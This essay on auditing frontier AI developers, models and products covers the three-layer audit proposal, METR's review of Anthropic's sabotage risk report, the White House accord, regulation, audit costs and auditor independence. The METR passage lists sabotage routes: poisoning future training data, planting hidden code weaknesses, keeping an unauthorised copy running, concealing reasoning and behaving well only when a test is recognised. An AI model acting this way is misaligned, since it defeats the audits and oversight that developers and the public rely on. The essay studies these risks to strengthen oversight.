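Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, among the first audits at AAL-1. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether Anthropic's own models might sabotage people's work. The report had concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models' own actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe.

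According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 could carry out sabotage. For example, the model might poison the training data of future models, plant hidden weaknesses in code, or keep a copy of itself running inside the company without permission. Many of these risks come from internal use, so the review covered an area that the three-layer scheme mostly misses.

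Anthropic's case rested on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR agreed with the first and mostly agreed with the other two, but objected that a model might learn to pursue a bad goal without ever writing it down. A model might also recognise a safety test without mentioning it, which would make its good behaviour in the test less reassuring.

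The work took about two months. From 20 August 2025, a small METR team could read the report without redactions, and it later saw both an internal review of the report and data from Anthropic's own tests. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in ways that would discourage it from writing down suspicious reasoning.

Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that outside questions can improve a company's account of itself. It also shows how much an AAL-1 audit depends on the company's answers, because METR learned of the problem only after Anthropic rechecked its records.

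Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers but managed to speak to only one, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with those answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models.

An early draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After both sides revised their documents, three significant and nine minor issues remained, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

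Anthropic chose the question and wrote the argument, and METR assessed whether the argument was sound. The review did not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so it is not a verdict on Anthropic as a whole.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A model used only inside the company has no such record of public use, so its auditors will need stronger evidence from elsewhere.

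The non-profit METR (2025) also announced plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, rather than for single models, and to combine the results into a picture of the whole industry. According to its website, METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

### How far the three layers can stretch

Mökander and colleagues could accept most of these criticisms without giving up their scheme. They wrote in 2023 that it was possible to add layers and to draw the boundaries between the audits differently. They might make changes like these:

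| Gap | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Untested versions of a model | The governance auditor compiles a full list, and the model auditor chooses what to test from it |
| Changed settings | Audit results lapse after a material change |
| Unsafe combinations | Application auditors test common combinations of products |
| Exposed weights | Security specialists join the governance audit |
| Internal models | Auditors test a model before its internal use begins and treat internal tools as applications |
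| Undisclosed models | The governance auditor checks how the company used its chips |

It would be easy to treat internal tools as applications, because a coding assistant for a developer's own staff is already a product built on a model. But application audits are selective, so someone would have to require them for the most capable internal models.

After these changes, auditors would examine much the same things inside a developer under either proposal. Mökander and colleagues would have to drop their claim that the three audits, as first described, are jointly sufficient, but they could still say that three layers are a sensible way to divide the work.

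### Exchanged reports or a lead auditor

Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to put the evidence together, instead of separate auditors who exchange reports. The lead auditor could hire specialists but would take responsibility for the scope, methods and conclusions. They suggest that lead auditors might also sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

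The best argument for a lead auditor is that auditors report only what they think is relevant. Suppose a governance auditor learns that a research team used 11,000 chips for "efficiency experiments" over three months. The team had proper approval, so the auditor leaves the experiments out of the summary for the model auditor, who tests the models on the official list and finds nothing wrong. Both auditors have done their jobs, but neither has asked whether the experiments produced a new model. A lead auditor with access to both sets of notes would be more likely to ask, and could send a specialist back to find out.

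METR's questions about training pressure are a small real example. The same team read Anthropic's answer and judged the safety argument that depended on it, so the team knew why the word "negligible" mattered. An auditor checking only that the company had answered every question might not have followed up.

There are also good arguments against having a single lead auditor. A lead auditor who misunderstands something can carry the mistake into every part of the audit, whereas three separate auditors might contradict one another and expose it. A company also has more to gain from winning over a single lead auditor than from winning over one of three. To reduce this danger, Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for much of their income, and at AAL-4 they call for several independently selected teams. A lead auditor would also still rely on summaries, because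 specialists on a large audit will condense their findings for the person in charge.

The number of organisations therefore matters less than whether anyone has the power to demand more work and is accountable for the gaps. Mökander and colleagues' proposal could keep three separate auditors and give that power to a coordinator. Without a coordinator, exchanging reports will probably work well for known problems, such as a weakness in a model card, but poorly for problems that nobody has yet recognised.

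Nobody has yet compared the two arrangements on the same company. A developer could do this by planting a dozen faults, some of them detectable only by combining evidence from two audits, and counting how many the auditors find under each arrangement.

### Products that other companies build

A company-wide audit of a developer misses the most when other firms turn the developer's models into products. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only use or build on someone else's model without significantly extending its abilities. FoloToy would probably be one of them. An auditor of OpenAI could check whether it screens its customers and how quickly it responds to complaints, but would not learn what FoloToy's bear, Kumma, tells children about matches unless somebody tested the bear.

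The loss is much smaller for ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs both the model and the product. It is greater for products that use older or downloadable models, because the proposal concentrates on models whose weights are not public and whose performance is within about a year of the best. A toymaker that chose a cheap old model, or a clinic that downloaded its model, might benefit little.

Brundage and colleagues expect high-risk uses of AI to need separate checks where the AI is deployed, so they do not present their audits as a replacement for product testing. They argue that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A regulator could therefore combine a company-wide audit of each leading developer, including its models, with application audits of risky products.

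That combination would still not cover the accounts department that connected two agents, because the department did not develop a model and does not sell its payment system. Application auditors could test the most popular pairs of agents but not every pair, so the department would need to test its own set-up with a few fake invoices before trusting it with real money.

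## Whether the three audits can be carried out

Outsiders already do some of the work that the three audits call for. Brundage and colleagues surveyed how outsiders examined the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. They found that outsiders mostly tested models, usually once and with the same access as any customer. A few could test a model before its release, and some government institutes had also tried working with internal documents or a model's written reasoning. Outsiders mainly examined whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks and, increasingly, whether models tend to deceive people.

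Developers often changed a system after testers had examined it, without letting them examine it again. Developers usually hired testers under confidential contracts and sometimes did not name them when publishing the results, so other companies could not easily hire the same people.

The governance layer got much less attention than the model layer. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture. Several groups grade companies' published safety frameworks, but have seldom had inside information to check the frameworks against.

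Testers also rarely examined the defences around customer accounts. A criminal can break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Researchers demonstrated this before companies found people doing it. To test for it, a tester has to pose as an ordinary customer, because a company that knows who the tester is may treat the accounts differently. Deeper access would not help with this, but the tester needs legal protection, because posing as a customer may break the company's terms of use.

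Participation in outside evaluation was voluntary and uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind published less about its own, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese systems that outsiders had tested before release.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They may therefore benefit from a bigger market for audits, although their account of the existing market is unflattering.

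### The White House accord

The biggest change of 2026 came from Washington. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced these:

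| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and dates for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

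One purpose of the controls is to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

Hiring an auditor is easier than carrying out the three audits. Stan points out that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. The announced commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see or who will read their reports. A company could meet the December deadline by paying a small firm to test a single chatbot.

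Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as four layers of oversight. All four apply to a single company, so they are more like the three lines of defence than the three audits. The magazine also reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Private reports would do little to build that confidence. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which might settle some of these questions.

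METR reviewed a second sabotage report from Anthropic and has piloted risk assessments with five developers. In August the European Union began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models.

### Which layers the rules reach

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Mökander and colleagues published their proposal in 2023. They thought that its checks on high-risk products resembled application audits, but that it had nothing like a governance or model audit. They wrote that such a law was unlikely to provide adequate safeguards without changes.

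The final Act fills part of this gap. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise independent external evaluations, which continue after a model is on the market. The promise does not apply when a company cannot find qualified evaluators, and this exception is significant because the field is so small.

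Auditing is even less developed at the governance level. Signatories to the Code have to write a safety framework, but an outsider who evaluates a model under the Code is not auditing the company that made it.

For products, the Act relies on conformity assessments. In certain cases, such as biometric systems, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the documentation, risk management and test results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). This comes close to an application audit, but the rules for high-risk products do not start until December 2027.

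In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, mainly require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. According to Brundage and colleagues, both laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, so they would do little about a model that flatters its users.

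| Instrument | Developer's organisation | Model | Products | Link between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Partly, through safety frameworks | Yes, with some outside evaluation | No | Developers give documentation to downstream firms |
| EU rules for high-risk products, from December 2027 | No | No | Yes, with outside assessors in some cases | Product makers report serious incidents to authorities |
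| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Partly, through published frameworks | Partly, through disclosures about risk | No | None |
| White House accord | Yes, with an external auditor and a board review | Partly, through monitoring | No | None |

Only the EU has rules for all three layers, and the strongest link between those layers goes only from the developer to the downstream firm. The accord calls for an external auditor but covers only the developer. In December 2026, none of these instruments would require anyone to audit an AI-powered talking bear.

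*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who is accountable for harm caused by language models, observes that the three-layer proposal is not mapped onto the laws that governments have since enacted. The table is a rough attempt at that mapping. A proper one would list who checks each duty in those laws, because a company's check on itself is not an audit.

### What the audits would cost

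Brundage and colleagues offer loose estimates of what an audit costs and call them highly uncertain. For a developer with four major releases a year, one audit per release at the two lowest of their four assurance levels would cost:

| Level | Each audit | Four releases |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | $300,000–600,000 | $1.2–2.4 million |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | $1 million or more | $4 million or more |

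The second row probably overstates the cost of repeat audits, because a company's release procedure and management do not change completely every three months. An auditor who already knows them could focus on what has changed.

Nobody has published prices for the three audits in the 2023 proposal. As an illustration, if an annual governance audit cost $1 million and each of the four model audits cost $450,000, the middle of the AAL-1 range, the developer would pay $2.8 million a year for these two layers.

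Application audits could vary much more in price. Many of the projects in Singapore's pilot took 50 to 100 hours. At 75 hours and an assumed rate of $200 an hour, a light audit costs $15,000. Assume that a fuller audit, with interviews and a study of real users, costs $100,000. If auditors examine *N* products at a price of *p* each, the yearly total is

$2.8 million + *N* × *p*

| Products audited | Total with light audits ($15,000 each) | Total with full audits ($100,000 each) |
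|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.95 million | $3.8 million |
| 100 | $4.3 million | $12.8 million |
| 1,000 | $17.8 million | $102.8 million |

Auditing the products costs as much as auditing the developer and the model combined once auditors examine 28 products fully or about 187 lightly. New releases raise the cost further. If auditors repeat the main tests after each product's next three releases, and each repeat costs a quarter of the original audit, the total for 100 light audits rises from $1.5 million to about $2.6 million.

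These sums are small for the developer. Training a large model can occupy 100,000 chips for a month, which costs $144 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. A year of governance and model audits would add about 2 per cent to that. But even $15,000 could be a serious expense for a start-up with a recipe app. This difference supports the proposal to make the first two audits compulsory and the third selective.

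The figures are also a reason to audit the model separately. If 1,000 products use the model, auditing the developer and the model costs $2,800 per product. No product auditor could do both audits for that price.

### Too few auditors

Staffing may be a bigger problem than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, METR has between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20.

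If there are 300 such people and a moderate audit takes eight of them four months, each audit takes 32 months of work. Auditing four releases a year from each of the 13 developers in the transparency index would then take 1,664 months of work, nearly half of the 3,600 that all 300 people can do in a year. This total doesn't include audits of products, and many of these people have other research to do.

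Brundage and colleagues thought that the field could soon cover most developers at the lower levels by drawing on people from related professions. Traditional security auditing, for example, is a mature business, though its auditors have less experience with AI-specific dangers. They expected the moderate level to become feasible in the first half of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought the two highest levels might be ready during 2027, also with heavy investment.

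Application audits need a different workforce. A children's doctor or a toy-safety inspector may be more useful than an expert on neural networks, and there are many more doctors and inspectors. They would still need to learn how language models fail.

### Who should audit, and who should pay

Mökander and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audits. They list five possible arrangements, each with a precedent in another field, and the 2024 chapter keeps the same five.

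| Who audits | Who pays | Precedent | Main advantage | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms that the developer chooses | The developer | Accounting firms | Competition encourages new methods | Firms go easy on clients to keep them |
| A government agency | Government, industry or both | US Food and Drug Administration | Uniform and independent | Slow, and other countries may not accept its verdict |
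| An industry body | Member companies, through fees | British Safety Council | Can spread costs and commission all three audits | Members may weaken the rules |
| Non-profit organisations | Grants and donations | Rainforest Alliance | No client to please | Little money, and access depends on goodwill |
| An international organisation | Member countries | International Atomic Energy Agency | Legitimate in many countries | Rival governments may refuse access |

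The 2023 paper discusses the strengths and weaknesses of only the first two. The concerns about the other three are fairly easy to foresee from current AI evaluation. METR, for instance, is a nonprofit, but it cannot review an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

The White House accord points towards the first arrangement, since each company is to hire its own auditor. Financial auditing gives good reason to worry about this. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

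Other fields commonly treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. Frontier AI hardly has enough clients for this rule to work. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 16.7 per cent of its income from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15 per cent and ten to meet the 10 per cent limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI. An audit firm could also take on other kinds of clients, such as product makers, but it might then have to judge a model that those clients depend on.

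Changing who pays the auditors would deal with the problem more directly. Regulators could collect the money and assign the auditors, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Contributions of $2,800 a year for each of 1,000 downstream products would cover the governance and model audits in the example above, and the developer would have no fee to withhold.

Insurers could pay too, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about harms for which someone might claim compensation, and these may not include a gradual increase in children's dependence on chatbots. Some insurers have also started to exclude all harm caused by AI. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way to pay, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

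The five arrangements can also be combined. Government testers are well suited to test models for dangerous abilities, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Private firms or non-profits could audit governance under rules that a public body sets. Sector regulators could carry out some application audits. Mökander and colleagues encourage this variety, but it makes coordination harder.

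### Can an auditor be independent and collaborative?

Under the proposal, auditors would be external to the company but would also help it find risks and shape its future models. These aims may conflict, depending on how the auditors help.

Some cooperation between a company and its auditors is harmless. The company has to explain its records, give auditors working accounts and answer their questions. It should also be able to point out mistakes in a draft report, as long as the auditors record its objections and what they changed. METR and Anthropic worked roughly like this on the first sabotage report.

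Penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its computers, is another encouraging example. The testers think like attackers to find weaknesses the company missed, then report them so the company can fix them. Brundage and colleagues see this as evidence that auditors can be adversarial in their analysis while working with the company.

A conflict of interest arises when auditors design the solution, because they may later have to judge their own work. For example, an auditor might find that a developer has no test for flattery, write one, and a year later have to judge whether the developer's tests are good enough. The auditor may sincerely believe the flattery test is excellent and may be the person least likely to notice its flaws. ISO's draft rules for certifiers forbid recommending specific solutions for this reason.

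The proposal could therefore keep most of its collaboration if it dropped the idea that auditors should shape future models. The auditor could report that a test is missing and explain why it matters, and somebody else could write the test. This would be somewhat less convenient for the developer. In a field with a few hundred specialists, it might also be hard to find a second expert who is not already auditing the company.

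Personal ties are a related problem, since many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that an auditor would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. They also suggest that people who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks instead of leading an audit. These are reasonable compromises for a young field, though readers of an audit report would want to know how much of the work such people did.

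An auditor that the developer doesn't pay can still depend on it for access. A non-profit that publishes a harsh review may not get early access to the next model, and usually no law entitles it to any. Several evaluation organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, bars payments that depend on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but neither rule stops a developer from inviting a different evaluator next time. To prevent this, auditors need a right of access that the developer can't withdraw after a bad report, and a voluntary scheme can't easily provide one.

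### How much access a product auditor needs

Mökander and colleagues want governance and model auditors to have deep access, but think that application auditors can usually manage with the product and public information. The 2024 chapter states that standard API access, which lets other software send requests to a system, should be enough.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits. A paper Casper co-wrote with Brundage and others also gives reasons for greater access. With access to a model's internals, auditors can retrain it, study its calculations and look for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. They can also test a version without safeguards to see how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

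The two groups disagree mainly about products. They are closer on model audits, because the 2023 proposal does not rely on black-box access for them. Current model audits do rely on it, so they fall short of what either group wants.

Whether a product can be audited depends on what the auditor intends to claim. An auditor who wants to show that a toy bear gives dangerous advice needs only the bear and time to question it. Showing that it almost never does so, or explaining why it did, takes much more, as the testers of the hospital summaries in Singapore's pilot found.

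But a product auditor can't get everything from the product's maker. FoloToy could have shown an auditor its system prompt, filters and conversation records, but not the weights of GPT-4o, which it didn't have. If every application audit required white-box access, OpenAI would have to admit a new team of auditors for each product that used its model, and doing that for 1,000 products would itself be a security risk.

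A better rule would give application auditors access to everything the downstream firm controls and leave the model's internals to the model auditor. This would be more access than the proposal asks for, but less than full white-box access. It would also make application audits depend heavily on the model audit. If the model auditor had only black-box access, none of the auditors would have examined the model's internals.

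New techniques may make it easier for companies to give auditors access without revealing their secrets. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tested software that runs an evaluation inside a protected area of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. Otherwise, a company could do better by hiding a weakness than by showing it.

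Full access is of limited use to an auditor if the developer has documented little. Verma and colleagues describe a fast-moving industry in which developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming. An auditor who can open every file may still find no record of where the training data came from.

### Who would coordinate the audits

The 2023 proposal depends on coordination but does not name a coordinator. It suggests that like-minded developers set up and fund an independent industry body to carry out or commission all three audits, which would partly fill this gap.

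Such a body would know which auditors were working on the same chain. It could require a model auditor to answer a question from a toymaker's auditor, and refuse to pay for a report that left the question unanswered. But it would depend on money from the developers, and it could not compel a company that had not joined. A downstream firm might also doubt that a body funded by OpenAI and its rivals would readily blame the model for a fault in the product.

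Nobody has this role under the current rules. In the EU, reports about models and reports about products go to different authorities. Under the White House accord, a board committee reviews whether its own company has complied. A Google director has no particular reason to know what auditors found in a product that someone else built on Google's model.

Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions that could help. One is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse. It would set standards, inspect the quality of audits and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. The other is a public tracker that would show each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, and would be updated when something important changes.

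Both are designed for audits of developers. To serve the three-layer scheme, the tracker would also have to list products and the model version each uses. Mökander and colleagues already want registries of application audits, so the two lists could be combined. An auditor who found a fault in one clinic's service could then look up the other services on the same version and warn their auditors. Some firms would object to revealing which model they use, but the body running the tracker could keep that information confidential and pass on the warnings itself.

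Such a register would be much cheaper than a new regulator and could start with a few volunteers. It could not force developers to fix faults, but it would make it harder for them to claim they had never heard of them.

### Evidence from real use

The case for the full scheme still rests mostly on argument. METR's reviews, Singapore's pilot and the joint exercise by nine jurisdictions each tested part of the scheme, but none followed a model from its developer to a finished product and back.

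The wider research has the same weakness. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and March 2026 and selected 122 studies, only 28 of which were empirical case studies. They rated 28 studies as high quality, 71 as medium and 23 as purely conceptual, and they complain that the research relies more on simulations and theory than on evidence from real deployments.

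The reviewers also compared 14 earlier surveys and proposals, including the three-layer scheme, on five criteria. They credited the scheme with a structured account of how to audit, gave it partial marks for its concept of accountability and its treatment of regulation, and found nothing in it on particular sectors or cybersecurity. The finding on cybersecurity is a little harsh, because the scheme includes tests for leaks of training data. The reviewers assigned the marks themselves and gave full marks only to their own framework. They also state that the EU's rules for high-risk systems have applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed them the month before. The comparison is a helpful guide to what each work covers, but it does not measure whether any of them reduces harm.

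A trial of all three audits would not have to be expensive. At the prices assumed above, one governance audit, one model audit and light audits of ten products would cost $1.6 million, and light audits of ten more products would add $150,000. The organisers could recruit 20 products that use the same model and randomly choose ten whose auditors exchange findings with the governance and model auditors. The auditors of the other ten would work alone. After six months, the organisers could compare how many serious faults each group had found, how many the companies had fixed, and how long the fixes took.

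Ten products in each group would be too few to detect a modest benefit, and a fix to the shared model would help both groups. The organisers would therefore have to record which auditor found each fault first and who told the developer. They would also need their own measures of success. Chaturvedi and colleagues list eight public collections of tests for language models, but all of them measure what a model produces, not whether a warning from a clinic reaches someone who can act on it.
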